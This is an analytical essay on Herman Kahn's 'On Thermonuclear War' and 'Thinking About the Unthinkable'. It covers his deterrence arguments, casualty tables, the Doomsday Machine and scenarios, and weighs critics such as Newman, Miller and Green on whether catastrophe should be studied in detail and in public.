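# Herman Kahn's "Thinking About the Unthinkable" (1962) and the ethics of studying catastrophe

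## The book that caused the quarrel

Herman Kahn (1922–1983) was an American physicist who spent much of the 1950s working out what would happen in a nuclear war. In 1960 he published the results as *On Thermonuclear War*. Such a war would be fought with hydrogen bombs, which explode with the force of millions of tons of TNT. Kahn asked how it might start, how the two sides might fight it, how many people would die and how long the survivors would need to rebuild. Some reviewers thought that no decent person could have written the book. Kahn answered them in 1962 with a second book, *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. People kept disagreeing after the Cold War about whether anyone ought to study a catastrophe in detail and in public, and they now have much the same argument about AI.

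In 1960 Kahn worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, a research institute funded by an Air Force contract. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026) traces RAND to General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who feared that the scientists who had helped win the Second World War would return to universities and industry. He put ten million dollars of leftover research money into keeping some of them. Their wartime speciality was operational research, the application of scientific method to tactics. British aircraft hunting U-boats, for instance, set their depth charges to explode at a hundred feet, because the average submarine had time to dive that far. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues noticed that a pilot could no longer tell where a submarine at that depth was, and so would miss it anyway. It made more sense to target submarines surprised near the surface. Crews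 reset the charges to twenty-five feet, and the results improved so much that captured German sailors suspected a new explosive. Kahn approaches nuclear war in a similar way, breaking a subject that other people discuss as a whole into cases and putting a number on each.

Kahn had the background for the book. A Senate document of January 1960, *Nature and feasibility of war and deterrence*, lists him in RAND's Physics Division. He had worked on the hydrogen bomb, and the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that his bomb calculations at one point occupied all twelve high-speed computers then running in the United States, in a history excerpted in Wang's *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (2014). According to the editors' introduction to a 1960 magazine article by Kahn, he had studied weapons and strategy for eleven years and had advised the Atomic Energy Commission and the federal civil defence office.

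### Deterrence, massive retaliation and civil defence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that retaliation would harm them more than the attack could benefit them. Because it depends on what the attacker believes, a country with an enormous arsenal can still fail to deter if the other side doubts that anyone would give the order to use it.

In the 1950s the United States relied on a blunt form of deterrence. Under massive retaliation, the policy that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in 1954, it threatened a very large nuclear reply even to lesser aggression, such as a conventional attack on an ally. The policy cost less than keeping large armies abroad, and the threat was at least plausible while the Soviet Union had little means of striking American cities. By 1960 the Soviet Union was acquiring those means, and carrying out the threat would have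 meant losing American cities in return.

Civil defence covers shelters, evacuation, stockpiles and other measures to keep civilians alive during and after an attack. It had little support in government. President Eisenhower disliked the expense and doubted that anyone could survive a nuclear war. RAND was wary too, because spending on fallout shelters would take money from the Air Force. Kahn wanted a large programme. When the administration turned down his ideas, he took leave from RAND in 1959 and went on a lecture tour.

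### What the book contains

The book grew out of Kahn's lectures. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writing on nuclear strategy, traces it to twelve hours of talks at Princeton in 1959, and Kaplan estimates that more than 5,000 people heard Kahn speak before it appeared. Princeton University Press published it in 1960, at 652 pages. It is shapeless, full of charts from the lectures, capitals, italics and long digressions on the two world wars. A senior colleague who saw the draft told Kahn to burn it. The book sold 30,000 copies in hardcover.

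Kahn argued against the picture of nuclear war that most of his readers had from Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* and its film adaptation, in which fallout kills everybody. In a short account of the book, the Hoover Institution identifies its main finding as "disasters come in very different sizes". Kahn thought the severity of a war would depend on the attacker's targets and weapons and on the defender's preparations. An attacker targeting bomber bases can explode his bombs high in the air, which harms the surrounding population much less than the ground bursts needed against buried missiles. Fewer people die if the population is in shelters than if it is in the street. Kahn accepted that any of these wars would probably be an unprecedented catastrophe for the defender, but he insisted that such a catastrophe "can be a far cry from an 'unlimited' one".

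In the opening chapter, Kahn included a table titled "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States", which pairs the number of dead with the time the economy would need to recover. It ranges from two million dead and a one-year recovery to 160 million dead and a hundred-year recovery.

The United States had about 180 million people in 1960. Two million dead would have been roughly one American in ninety, a horrible loss that would still have left a recognisable country. With 160 million dead, only one American in nine would have been alive. From one end of the table to the other, deaths rise eightyfold and recovery time a hundredfold. Kahn argued that anyone who calls both outcomes "the end" and looks no further ignores a difference of 158 million lives. He also thought that policy could affect which outcome a country suffered. By one of his estimates, a national network of shelters would cut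 American deaths in a third world war from 30 million to 10 million.

Kahn didn't offer the rows as forecasts. In passages that Wohlstetter collects, Kahn says that people are right to be suspicious of calculations, that the results of a missile attack are not really mathematically predictable, and that he has sprinkled his text with "could" and "about" for that reason. He defends using numbers anyway on the grounds that a listener can dispute "ten million" but learns almost nothing from "terrible losses." The recovery column is the less reliable of the two. Kahn's best precedent was the Soviet Union, which rebuilt in six years after losing a third of its wealth in the Second World War, when the Germans occupied territory that held 40 percent of its people and industry. But that destruction came over several years and left the industry east of the front working. A country hit by hundreds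 of hydrogen bombs in a day or two might have neither advantage.

Below the last row, Kahn printed the question "Will the survivors envy the dead?" His answer was no. He granted that there would be far more human tragedy after a war, but held that most of the survivors and their children could still lead "normal and happy lives". He applied the same reasoning to food, which would be sorted into five grades by radioactivity. The cleanest would go to children and pregnant women. The fourth grade would go to people over about fifty, most of whom would die of something else before a slow cancer could develop, and the fifth would go to animals.

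Kahn's tone strongly affected how people took his work. When calculations showed that even an attack on purely military targets would kill two million people, Kahn said that *only* two million would die, according to Wang's excerpts from Kaplan. He also made jokes in his lectures. His RAND colleague Bernard Brodie told him that levity was never legitimate on this subject, and the mathematician James R. Newman called the book "a moral tract on mass murder" in a review quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005).

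### Why a threat needs a casualty estimate

A reader could accept everything in the table and still ask why anyone should dwell on it. Kahn did so because he thought deterrence depended on it.

Kahn divided deterrence into three types according to what it was meant to prevent, a scheme that already appears in the abstract of his RAND paper *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960). The first type deters a direct attack on the United States. The second, which is harder to achieve, deters extreme provocations elsewhere, such as an invasion of Western Europe. The third deters small provocations, for which Kahn thought limited, tit-for-tat responses would be enough.

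A February 1961 review in The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, retells one of Kahn's scenarios about a Soviet invasion of Europe. A scenario is a detailed, imagined course of events used to test plans, not to predict. In this one, Moscow announces that from tomorrow it will take over Western Europe at the rate of one country a month, and it sets out the President's options. If he defends a country with limited means, the fighting will devastate that country, whose government will probably ask him not to. If he launches everything, Soviet missiles and bombers will destroy American cities. Moscow concludes that he had better acquiesce. The month's delay is clever because a sudden attack might provoke a furious reply, but a President with four weeks to think will see that an all-out strike is suicide, and the Soviet leaders know he will see it.

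For the American threat to work, then, the President must be able to consider the losses he would suffer by carrying it out and still prefer them to giving way. He therefore needs some idea of how large those losses would be, and he has a reason to reduce them. Louis Menand, in a *New Yorker* essay that Wang also excerpts, compares this to a parent warning a child about a car. "You get one scratch on that car and I'll kill you" sounds fiercer than a week's grounding, but the child need only worry about the grounding. In the same way, Moscow will not believe the American threat if it is sure that Washington will not accept twenty million dead.

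Kahn regarded shelters as part of deterrence, and talk of surviving a war as part of preventing one. In a 1960 magazine article, he wrote that a United States unwilling to take a retaliatory blow had in effect signed a nonaggression treaty with Moscow, with "almost 200,000,000 American hostages" to guarantee it. He illustrated the danger with a new Berlin crisis "in two or three years", in which American diplomats hint at something very violent but are afraid to spell it out, because no specific threat would be credible.

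The argument is sound within its limits, but it creates a difficulty that Kahn recognized. A country that shelters its people and acquires the means to strike first, so that others will believe its threats, also looks as if it is preparing to attack. Kahn warned repeatedly against looking "trigger-happy". If each side fears that the other is about to strike, he wrote, a minor crisis or an accident could set off a war that neither wanted. His remedy was forces so well protected that a government could wait before using them, together with arms control, on which the Crimson reviewer counted at least fifteen concrete proposals. It is less clear than he made it sound that a government can look both ready to fight and unlikely to start a war.

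### The Doomsday Machine

The most famous passage in the book is an argument against pure massive retaliation, though many people have since mistaken it for a proposal. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted it in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. Kahn imagines that the United States could, for ten billion dollars, build a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Engineers bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that takes readings from hundreds of sensors around the country. If five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets off the device.

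The Doomsday Machine looks close to ideal as a deterrent to direct attack. Elsewhere in the book, Kahn says a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, proof against accident and controllable. Leaving aside coding errors, which Kahn did mention, the machine does well on all but the last. A President who lost his nerve couldn't stop it, because he has no say in whether it goes off. Yet almost nobody wants it, because a failure, Kahn says, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought most leaders would sooner surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

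Kahn then tries to extend the Doomsday Machine to lesser offences. In the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry version, Washington writes a criminal code for the Soviet Union and tells Moscow that the computer will blow up the world at the first violation. The Soviet government rushes to build its own machine and publish its own code, and the two codes conflict at once, since the opening paragraph of each presumably forbids the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. A milder version, the Homicide Pact Machine, would only guarantee that the two countries destroy each other. Many sensible people in 1960 believed they were relying on something close to this, and Kahn remarks that the idea is dangerous precisely because it no longer seems bizarre.

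Anyone who recoils from the machine has conceded that it matters what happens when deterrence fails. They can then hardly refuse to examine the different ways it might fail, which leads back to the table of outcomes. The argument is effective against an all-or-nothing policy, but it doesn't show that leaders could keep a real war within the table's upper rows once it had begun. Kahn needed other evidence for that.

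In an aside that bears on the whole quarrel, Kahn admits that he used to be wary of discussing the Doomsday Machine at all, in case "some colonel" issued a formal requirement for one. He had considered that describing a terrible thing might help to bring it about, but decided that he need not have worried because everyone he spoke to rejected the idea. The film director Stanley Kubrick, who had read the book closely and met Kahn several times, gave the Soviet Union a Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* in 1964, and the joke became associated with Kahn.

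### The second book

The book's notoriety strained Kahn's position at RAND, and he left. On 20 July 1961 he founded the Hudson Institute at Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with Max Singer, a young lawyer and former RAND colleague, and the attorney Oscar Ruebhausen. Five days later President Kennedy gave a televised speech about the crisis in Berlin, which Kahn had imagined happening later, and asked Congress for money to find and stock fallout shelters.

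Civil defence, once a specialist's enthusiasm, became a subject of everyday conversation. Magazines printed shelter plans, and clergymen argued over whether a family would be justified in using a gun to keep neighbours out of its shelter. Others objected that shelters would save hardly anyone or would make war easier to contemplate. Kahn now had an audience for his views. He also had an interest in the outcome, since Hudson's first major research contract came from the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense.

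Horizon Press published *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962. Written for lay readers, it is much shorter than its predecessor and includes an early version of Kahn's "escalation ladder", sixteen steps by which a crisis might climb towards all-out war. A reviewer later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Kahn had learned from his first reception the difference between shaking people out of apathy and shocking them, and had applied the lesson here. Kahn still defended his main point. In the opening chapter, *In Defense of Thinking*, which takes up the first 38 pages, he replies to his reviewers that somebody has a duty to study nuclear war.

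## Kahn's case that studying nuclear war is a duty

"In Defense of Thinking" begins with forced prostitution in Victorian England. By Kahn's account, brothels took in thousands of girls a year, from every class, by force or fraud, and the trade went on in England for years after the Continent had largely wiped it out. He argues that it lasted because decent people could not mention it, so nobody could rouse the public against it and the girls knew too little to protect themselves. Kahn then turns to illnesses that people used to find shameful, such as tuberculosis, venereal disease and cancer. He thinks thousands still go untreated because they don't know the symptoms, are embarrassed by them, or find the idea too horrible to consider.

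Kahn accepts that it is often better not to think about something bad if thinking about it won't improve it. Everyone is going to die, for example, and he says it is surely a good thing that few of us spend much time on the fact. He allows that silence may even prevent some evils, but thinks it goes too far "when our reluctance to consider danger brings danger nearer".

Kahn's argument therefore implies that somebody has a duty to study a catastrophe only if it could really happen, study could make it less likely or less deadly, and the study does not create more danger than it removes. The Victorian comparison can't show that thermonuclear war meets those conditions. Reformers knew that the brothels existed and what closing them would involve, whereas in 1962 nobody had fought a thermonuclear war or could point to one that study had prevented. Talking about how to fight a war might also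 add to the danger by alarming the other side, whereas talking about cancer doesn't cause cancer.

Kahn also has a direct argument, which is stronger than the comparison. Hydrogen bombs exist, and most Americans are unwilling either to disarm unilaterally or to start a preventive war, so the United States will keep weapons that someone might fire by accident or without authority. The government runs these risks whether or not it examines them, and it will manage them better if it knows what they are. Kahn also thinks it is dangerous to assume the worst, because people who are sure that war means annihilation neglect their preparations and may come to favour striking first or giving way.

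A supporter of unilateral disarmament would reject the premise that the weapons are staying. Kahn answers that disarmament also needs study. One question is whether a disarmed United States would depend on the Russians for protection from the Chinese. Another is whether, if the case for disarming depends on how much damage a war would do, it is acceptable to risk half a billion or a billion people but not three billion. Anyone who argues from the size of the catastrophe needs some estimate of it, so the argument for study applies even to people who disagree with Kahn about nearly everything else.

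### Whether anyone should study it in detail

Kahn accepts that some critics of *On Thermonuclear War* disputed its strategy or methods, but he says much of the criticism was about whether anyone should have written such a book at all. He compares those critics to ancient kings who punished messengers for bringing bad news. The punishment only delayed the news, and the kings made worse decisions without it. Kahn means that horror at a war is not evidence against a report about it. The comparison assumes that the messenger has his facts right. But a messenger from a battlefield has seen the battle, while Kahn was estimating the results of a war that hadn't happened, so it would have been reasonable to ask him how he knew.

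He then lists three objections. The first is that nobody should think about these problems in a detailed and rational way. The second is that the military, or at least the government, should do the thinking in secret. The third is that outsiders may do some of it but should not publish the results.

One form of the first objection is that such thinking makes planners callous. Kahn replies that decision makers have had these questions forced on them and must face them, however hard-hearted the discussion sounds. He doesn't really deny the effect. He says the analyst would ideally have "a disciplined empathy", but that the mind recoils from working deeply on these problems while staying constantly aware of the human tragedy. He settles for detachment and defends it with the example of a surgeon. Nobody shows a surgeon photographs of the patient's children during the operation or expects a surgical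 textbook to caption a picture "A particularly deplorable tumor".

The comparison with a surgeon shows that a person can be detached while working and still care about the result. It is weaker as a reason to trust the analyst. A surgeon learns from thousands of earlier operations and soon finds out whether this one has worked, whereas the analyst has no earlier thermonuclear wars to learn from and can fully test his advice only if one takes place.

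Kahn uses the surgeon again to answer people who attack the analyst's character. They reason that only a callous person could think about such things, or that a man who studies war must like it. Kahn likens this to suspecting that every surgeon is a repressed sadist. Even if that were true, he says, the surgeon could be doing useful work. In a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, Kahn cites the physicist Leo Szilard's remark that politicians always ask why a man said something, whereas scientists ask whether it is true. Kahn grants that motives matter, but thinks that in national security they probably matter less than whether the man is right.

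This works well for claims that a reader can check. Many of Kahn's claims were about secret weapons or events that had never happened, and a reader who can't test a claim has good reason to ask who is making it and who is paying for the work. Hudson's funders included the government's civil defence office.

Other people would accept the study of nuclear war if analysts approached it with enough awe. Kahn replies that "One does not do research in a cathedral." He says awe suits those who come to worship, but people who want to analyse and change something do better with a factual and sometimes colourful manner. He thinks it is good if everyday language jars, because a realistic discussion of thermonuclear war should be disturbing. He offers no evidence that solemn analysts do worse work. He also limits his claim to technical discussion and research, so it doesn't settle how to write for the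 general public, for whom he intended this book.

Kahn's argument is stronger against people who want the choice to be simple. If the present system is certain to end in annihilation, almost any alternative is better and there is no need to compare them. If annihilation is only possible, somebody has to weigh the risks of the present system against those of the alternatives. Kahn suspects that some critics insist annihilation is certain because this spares them the comparison. He can't know their motives, and by Szilard's standard they shouldn't matter, but his reasoning about certainty and risk is correct whatever they are.

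The last form of the objection is that calculation is useless when the decision makers are irrational. Kahn compares this to saying that nobody can rationally design a safety system for an insane asylum because the inmates are irrational. No superintendent would dismiss the engineer and give the design to a patient. The engineer plans for irrational behaviour, and so can the strategist. Kahn does this later in the book when he considers a new Hitler armed with thermonuclear weapons. A leader who is mad, or who can convincingly pretend to be, has a bargaining advantage because the other side must be the reasonable one. If the madness is convincing enough, Kahn concludes, deterrence alone will not work. This analysis supports his claim that one can reason about unreasonable people. The asylum is an easier case than the Cold War, though, because the superintendent has authority over the patients.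 A strategist only advises one government, and its own leaders may be among the irrational people he has to plan for.

To those who complained of the "icy rationality" of RAND and Hudson, Kahn was tempted to reply, "Would you prefer a warm, human error?" A mistake kills just as many people when a compassionate person makes it, but a detached analyst can be wrong too, which Kahn's question leaves out. Elsewhere in the chapter, he concedes that oversimplified models and bad assumptions may mislead analysts. He complains that critics seldom attack those weaknesses seriously, though he would expect them to. In effect, he is asking critics to object to how he studied nuclear war rather than to his studying it at all.

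### Whether the work should stay secret

Kahn mostly answers the second and third objections together, as one question about public discussion. One objector gave him the example of a parent in a burning building who can save only one of two children. The objector argued that the parent would decide on the spur of the moment, that agonising over the choice beforehand would have made no difference, and that doing so in front of the children would have been particularly bad.

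Kahn allows that this may be true of the parent. He says a nation is different because what it can do in a crisis depends heavily on its earlier intellectual and physical preparations. His answer could also apply to the parent, who might have bought a ladder after thinking about fires a month earlier. This answers the claim that advance thought is useless, but it doesn't address the children, who have to listen and who represent the public in the comparison.

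Others objected that public discussion might tell the Soviets too much or weaken American resolve, and some people found it distasteful, like a drugstore display of an undertaker's tools. In an otherwise confident chapter, Kahn admits that some or all of the objections may be well taken: "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong."

Kahn argues that the public should be informed about nuclear war because it will decide policy, directly or indirectly, in any case. He quotes an unnamed author: "In a democracy, when experts disagree, laymen must resolve the disagreement." Kahn also thinks that people outside official channels may have ideas that officials have missed. He expects a taboo on the subject to reinforce itself. If critics call every attempt at detachment callous, specialists withdraw into private discussions, so laymen know less and are more outraged when they finally hear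 professionals talking about it.

This argument does not rely on analogy, but it is conditional. Kahn says the objections are wrong "if we expect our people to participate rationally" in decisions about their own survival. Someone who would rather leave nuclear strategy to elected leaders and their advisers could accept the chapter up to this point and still want the charts kept secret.

Kahn also accepts that some technical details of weapons, especially their weaknesses, must stay secret. He sees that this weakens his position. The public can't judge whether testing atomic weapons is worth the political and physical harm unless it knows the military benefit, which may be classified. To that extent, he says, democracy has to compromise with the Cold War. He finds some comfort that open sources often come reasonably close to the classified figures, so people can debate many of the hardest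 questions about as well without secret material. This may well be right, but his readers had to take it on trust because, unlike Kahn, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, they couldn't compare the open figures with the secret ones.

### Four ways a war could start

Kahn's duty depends on study being useful, and the best way to show that is to produce some useful study. The next part of the book, which Wohlstetter summarises, divides the origins of a thermonuclear war into four kinds:

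- **Inadvertent war** begins by accident.
- **War by miscalculation** begins when one side misreads the other.
- **Calculated war** begins when a government decides that striking first is its best option.
- **Catalytic war** begins when a third party brings the two main powers into conflict, as in 1914.

The division is useful because a precaution against one kind of war can make another more likely. A person who thinks of nuclear war as a single event with a single cause would miss this trade-off. Forces on constant alert are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but they also increase the risk of an accident. Wohlstetter notes from the earlier book that Kahn had asked people whether they would prefer a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a one per cent risk of accidental war, or a force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the force that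 was safe from accidents.

Studying nuclear war closely can also reveal safeguards that nobody designed. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, a later passage of the book, Kahn (1962) observes that escalating a quarrel to serious violence still takes a good deal of mobilisation, transport and supply. The delay acts as a safety feature, which would disappear if every country had nuclear weapons ready to use.

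Kahn thought people tended to underestimate the chance of war, and he took his example from the months before the Second World War. In December 1938, he reports, Lloyd's of London was offering odds of 32 to 1 against war in 1939, which imply a chance of about three per cent. On 7 August 1939, ten of twelve European reporters in a poll said there would be no war, but Germany invaded Poland on 1 September.

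Lloyd's did quote such odds. TIME's *Foreign News* reported in 1935 that Lloyd's underwriters had been offering 25 to 1 against a war involving Britain in the next twelve months, and had cut the odds to 10 to 1 after Hitler repudiated the Treaty of Versailles. If Kahn's figure is right and the terms were similar, underwriters with money at stake thought war less likely at the end of 1938 than in the spring of 1935, although Germany had since taken Austria and the Sudetenland.

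The example is striking, but one war chosen because it happened can't establish a general tendency. Events with a three per cent chance do sometimes occur, and a fair test would include the years in which people expected a war that never came, along with Kahn's own forecasts. According to Wohlstetter, he feared in 1960 that without clearer thinking there would be a "cataclysm" by 2000, perhaps as early as 1965. The example does show that well-informed people can feel safe shortly before a catastrophe, which is enough for Kahn to argue against relying on that feeling.

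### Scenarios

Historians can study how earlier wars began, but thermonuclear wars are "fortunately, unexperienced events", as Kahn wrote in a passage quoted in Galison's history of scenarios, *The Future of Scenarios* (2014). Kahn's substitute for experience was the scenario, which he presented in a chapter called "Some Strange Aids to Thought". Vector's *Facing the Strategic Sublime* (2022), an essay on scenario planning, quotes another phrase that Kahn and his RAND colleagues used for what scenarios supply, "ersatz experience".

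Kahn claimed that scenarios draw attention to possibilities planners might overlook and make analysts work through details that abstract discussion skips. Unlike a purely mathematical model, he argued, a scenario can deal with psychology, politics and military force together. Analysts can also use one to replay a past crisis with a different outcome.

One of his examples is a comic conversation between the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and a general who wants to attack the United States. The general promises that if Khrushchev presses three hundred buttons, there is a good chance of escaping unharmed and no chance of suffering as much as in the Second World War. When Khrushchev worries about defectors, the general says he has chosen only officers with families whom the state can punish. Khrushchev, still unhappy with the plan, imagines telephoning the order to fire and hearing an officer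 complain of a bad connection. When he threatens to have the man boiled in oil, the officer thanks him and says he has now clearly heard the order not to fire.

On paper, the general's figures make a calculated war look favourable. But they omit a point that comes up in the conversation, that hundreds of frightened people would have to obey. In this case, imagining the attack in detail makes it look harder to carry out.

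In another scenario, suited to a role-playing exercise, a nuclear weapon explodes at an American bomber base near Mobile, Alabama, and kills 50,000 people. The President learns that the location is consistent with accident or sabotage and that there is only a slight chance that the bomb was an enemy's. The players have to decide what he does next. Even if no such explosion ever happens, the exercise can reveal that nobody knows who would advise the President or how long he could wait.

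Kahn attached no probabilities to these stories, since he didn't mean them as forecasts, as Millett points out in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (2014). A detailed story tends to feel more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. Kahn saw this danger, and in a later essay quoted by Campa (2023), in *From Data to Scenarios*, he says that scenarios normally cannot and should not be used to "prove" anything, and calls them "literary and pedagogical tools".

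That restriction matters most for his boldest claim, that a nuclear war could stop before it became total. Most people pictured what Kahn called a "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything at once. *Closed System*, Shuttleworth's review of the book in New Left Review, describes Kahn's alternatives. In one, the two sides destroy a city each, then perhaps another, until one calls a halt. In another, they attack only military targets and avoid cities. If such a war ended early enough, it could kill fewer people than the Second World War.

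A scenario can show that a limited war is conceivable, but Kahn needs other evidence that one is likely to stay limited, and he looks for it in history and psychology. He says that nations have usually fought for definite, limited objectives and that most people value survival above revenge. But the leaders in those earlier wars had weeks or months to reconsider, and their capitals were usually still standing. Kahn also remarks that Americans tend to see anyone who uses force as a criminal who should be destroyed, not negotiated with. If he is right, this weakens his case, because an American president would be one of the two people who had to agree to stop. Shuttleworth accepts that a war confined to military targets is theoretically possible but finds that Kahn has substantiated few of his conclusions, a fair criticism of his claim that such a war is likely to stay limited.

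### Humour and imagination

The book also defends the jokes that had offended people in the lectures. Kahn writes, in a passage that Wohlstetter reprints, that thermonuclear war is not a joke but that serious discussion of it can include humour. He argues that a funny example is often the clearest way to make a point, and that the shock can dislodge a conventional assumption. Humour also keeps an audience awake through a briefing that may last three days. It relieves the grimness too, which matters because "People in a state of horror are not good analysts".

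A joke from one of his briefings, reprinted in the Washington Examiner, shows what he had in mind. The United States wants Moscow to believe that it would retaliate ferociously, but if war came it would want to hold back. Kahn proposes making command of the bomber force hereditary and giving it to someone like the fierce General Curtis LeMay. The post of assistant would also be hereditary, and the assistant's job would be to shoot LeMay when war breaks out. The joke illustrates the same difficulty as the Doomsday Machine, which deters well because nobody can call it off. Kahn's defence works for jokes like this one, which are funny only to people who understand the problem. But his claim about horror is a guess about psychology, and he doesn't consider whether people who have been made comfortable are also poor analysts.

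Edmund Levin, writing in the Washington Examiner, traces Kahn's best-known remark on imagination to a 1963 paper, not to *Thinking About the Unthinkable*. In it, Kahn asks whether analysts risk losing themselves in "a maze of bizarre improbabilities" and answers that the danger is a "lack of imagination, rather than an excess of it". The reporters of August 1939 showed that lack of imagination. Yet an official with a limited budget can't prepare for everything an analyst can imagine, and scenarios without probabilities don't help him decide where to start. In another later passage, which Campa quotes, Kahn says that the analyst has less responsibility for immediate decisions than the official does, and so should be more willing to take the unlikely and the bizarre seriously. That leaves the official to decide which of the analyst's imagined wars to spend money preparing for.

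## The critics' case, and what Kahn's reply does not answer

In "In Defense of Thinking", the opening chapter of his 1962 book, Kahn complained that critics rarely attacked his competence, apart from "irrelevant references to game theory and computers". When they did, he wrote, the attacks were usually so half-hearted that exposing incompetence couldn't be their real purpose. Some critics did object to the subject itself. Others accepted the study of nuclear war but thought Kahn had done it badly, and the chapter barely answers them.

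### Newman and the fear of making war ordinary

James R. Newman, an editor of Scientific American, reviewed *On Thermonuclear War* in the magazine in 1961. He asked whether Herman Kahn really existed, since no one could write or think like this. Kahn said he had responded to the doubts by gaining another ten pounds. In an extract printed by the Washington Examiner, Newman describes the book as a tract on how to plan and commit mass murder, "how to get away with it, how to justify it". He also charged Kahn with "bloodthirsty irrationality", according to *The Great Deterrent Dialogue*, a 1963 survey of the deterrence debate in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

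Most of this is abuse, and Kahn's comparison with the surgeon answers it well enough. But the words "get away with it" and "justify it" raise a more serious worry. Once an analyst has worked out that a war would kill ten million people rather than a hundred million, the smaller number can start to look like an acceptable loss. A government that would never have considered the war might then consider it.

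A reviewer in The New York Review of Books spelled out this worry in 1965, when Kahn published *On Escalation*. The book extends his ladder of crises to forty-four rungs. The reviewer thought Kahn had taken the mystery out of nuclear war, and that this horrified people because they expected a war that seemed more ordinary to be more likely. For most people, "its unthinkability is the only guarantee of its improbability." Kahn had some sympathy with this view and conceded that the more both sides believe in nuclear bargaining, the more likely they are to try it and lose control of it. He answered that governments will escalate their quarrels anyway and had better know the risks. The reviewer fairly called that answer "not such a bad one", but it assumes that studying nuclear war doesn't change the number of crises, which is the point in dispute.

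The reviewer also came close to a prediction, writing that the unthinkable had become a commonplace and asking who would be shocked if the President used small atomic bombs in Vietnam the next day. No president used them, but the same review gives Kahn's own explanation of American restraint in that war. When a London Times correspondent asked him why the United States didn't use its enormous power there, he answered "public opinion". If he was right, public feeling was holding the government back, and the critics had good reason to protect that feeling.

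Kahn also wanted to protect the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Edmund Levin notes in the Washington Examiner that he was an early advocate of an American pledge not to use them first. Kahn also opposed small battlefield nuclear weapons, even if they were militarily useful, because they would blur the line between nuclear and ordinary war. So he and his critics disagreed about a fairly narrow question, whether reading about nuclear war in detail makes people less horrified by it.

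His readers provide some evidence. The physicist Ralph Lapp classified Kahn as a "disarmamentor". James Pinkerton recounts in The American Conservative's *Clown Prince of Nuclear War* that Senator Hubert Humphrey entered an abridged version of the first book in the Congressional Record, and that the socialist Norman Thomas, who wanted universal disarmament, thought Kahn deserved the attention of people like himself. Norman Podhoretz, the editor of Commentary, wrote that to persuade a sceptic that there was no security in the balance of terror, he would send him to Kahn "far sooner than to the writings of the unilateralists and the nuclear pacifists."

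None of these readers seems to have become keener on war. But their views were already settled, and the effect that worried the critics would show up mainly among officials, in private. Christianity Today's *Review of Current Religious Thought* (July 1962) described a group of writers trying to work out when a thermonuclear war might be waged "with some semblance of justice", and said Kahn's book was "never far out of sight" in their discussions. So people did use Kahn to discuss whether nuclear war could be justified, much as Newman feared. But anyone who asks whether a war could be just needs an estimate of the dead, and may well decide that it could not.

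Reason's *On Herman Kahn*, a short post, quotes Podhoretz and replies that the balance of terror finally did work. The two superpowers did get through the Cold War without a nuclear exchange, but that would be unsurprising even if the balance was rather dangerous, as well as expected if it was safe. With a one per cent chance of war each year, the chance of avoiding war for forty-five years is still about 64 per cent.

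### Miller and the missing awe

William Lee Miller made a milder complaint in *Worldview*, a magazine about ethics and foreign affairs, in April 1961. He defended Kahn against the "absurd" habit of blaming writers for the world they discuss, but found the book amoral rather than immoral. He wrote that technical and mathematical treatment of social problems could yield important knowledge but was "fatally defective" at the highest moral and philosophical level. He also thought people should contemplate modern war with "a certain awe". Kahn quotes these passages in a friendly letter that the magazine printed in October under the heading *On Thermonuclear War* (Kahn, 1961).

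Kahn conceded that a technical approach is not enough at the moral level, and that people feel a basic revulsion at weapons of mass destruction "that should not be overcome". He explained that he had not stressed this revulsion because he was writing for professional students of the subject, who would have found the book less persuasive if he had. He also thought that readers whose revulsion was already well developed were unlikely to lose it. He added that without technical knowledge, moral understanding rests on ignorance or error.

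Kahn's answer on awe was the one about cathedrals that he used again in the 1962 book. He also borrowed Miller's remark that clergymen become insensitive to holiness by constantly handling holy things, and took it to mean that nobody can work while feeling intense awe. He concluded that society needs both dispassionate research and humane concern, and that neither would help much without the other.

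The remark about clergymen also counts against Kahn. If handling holy things dulls a priest, handling casualty estimates presumably dulls an analyst, and Kahn's only answer is that the work requires it. He relies on other people to feel the moral concern. But an analyst makes some moral judgements before he hands over his figures. Kahn's casualty table counts American dead and leaves out Soviet ones, and a President who uses it to decide how many deaths to risk for Western Europe may not notice that the choice to exclude Soviet deaths was made for him.

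### Where the numbers came from

The political scientist Philip Green objected that Kahn and others claimed the authority of science for something that wasn't science. He did not object to scholars setting out the alternatives in nuclear policy and their likely consequences. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay for the magazine Dissent, he asked where the numbers came from in RAND's July 1958 report on civil defence, which Kahn's chapters on survival drew on.

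Green argued that Kahn and his colleagues had mostly made up their figures. Nobody had ever observed a nuclear war, or civil defence in one, so the "method of science" had no data to work on. Green found that Kahn put the deaths from a "likely" attack at anything from 2 to 90 million and hardly ever repeated a figure. He could see no principle behind Kahn's choice of data in any given case, so nobody else could repeat the analysis. Kahn also had not supplied the references a reader would need to trace his assumptions.

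This criticism is partly unfair, because Kahn was estimating many different wars and a wide range isn't a mistake in itself. But a reader needs to know which assumptions lead to 2 million and which to 90 million, and why either attack is likely.

Green's most damaging evidence is a passage from Kahn's own *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn says he is fairly confident that a country like the United States could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties "if they occurred by themselves". But he admits that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study", and that if everything happened together "one cannot help but have some doubts."

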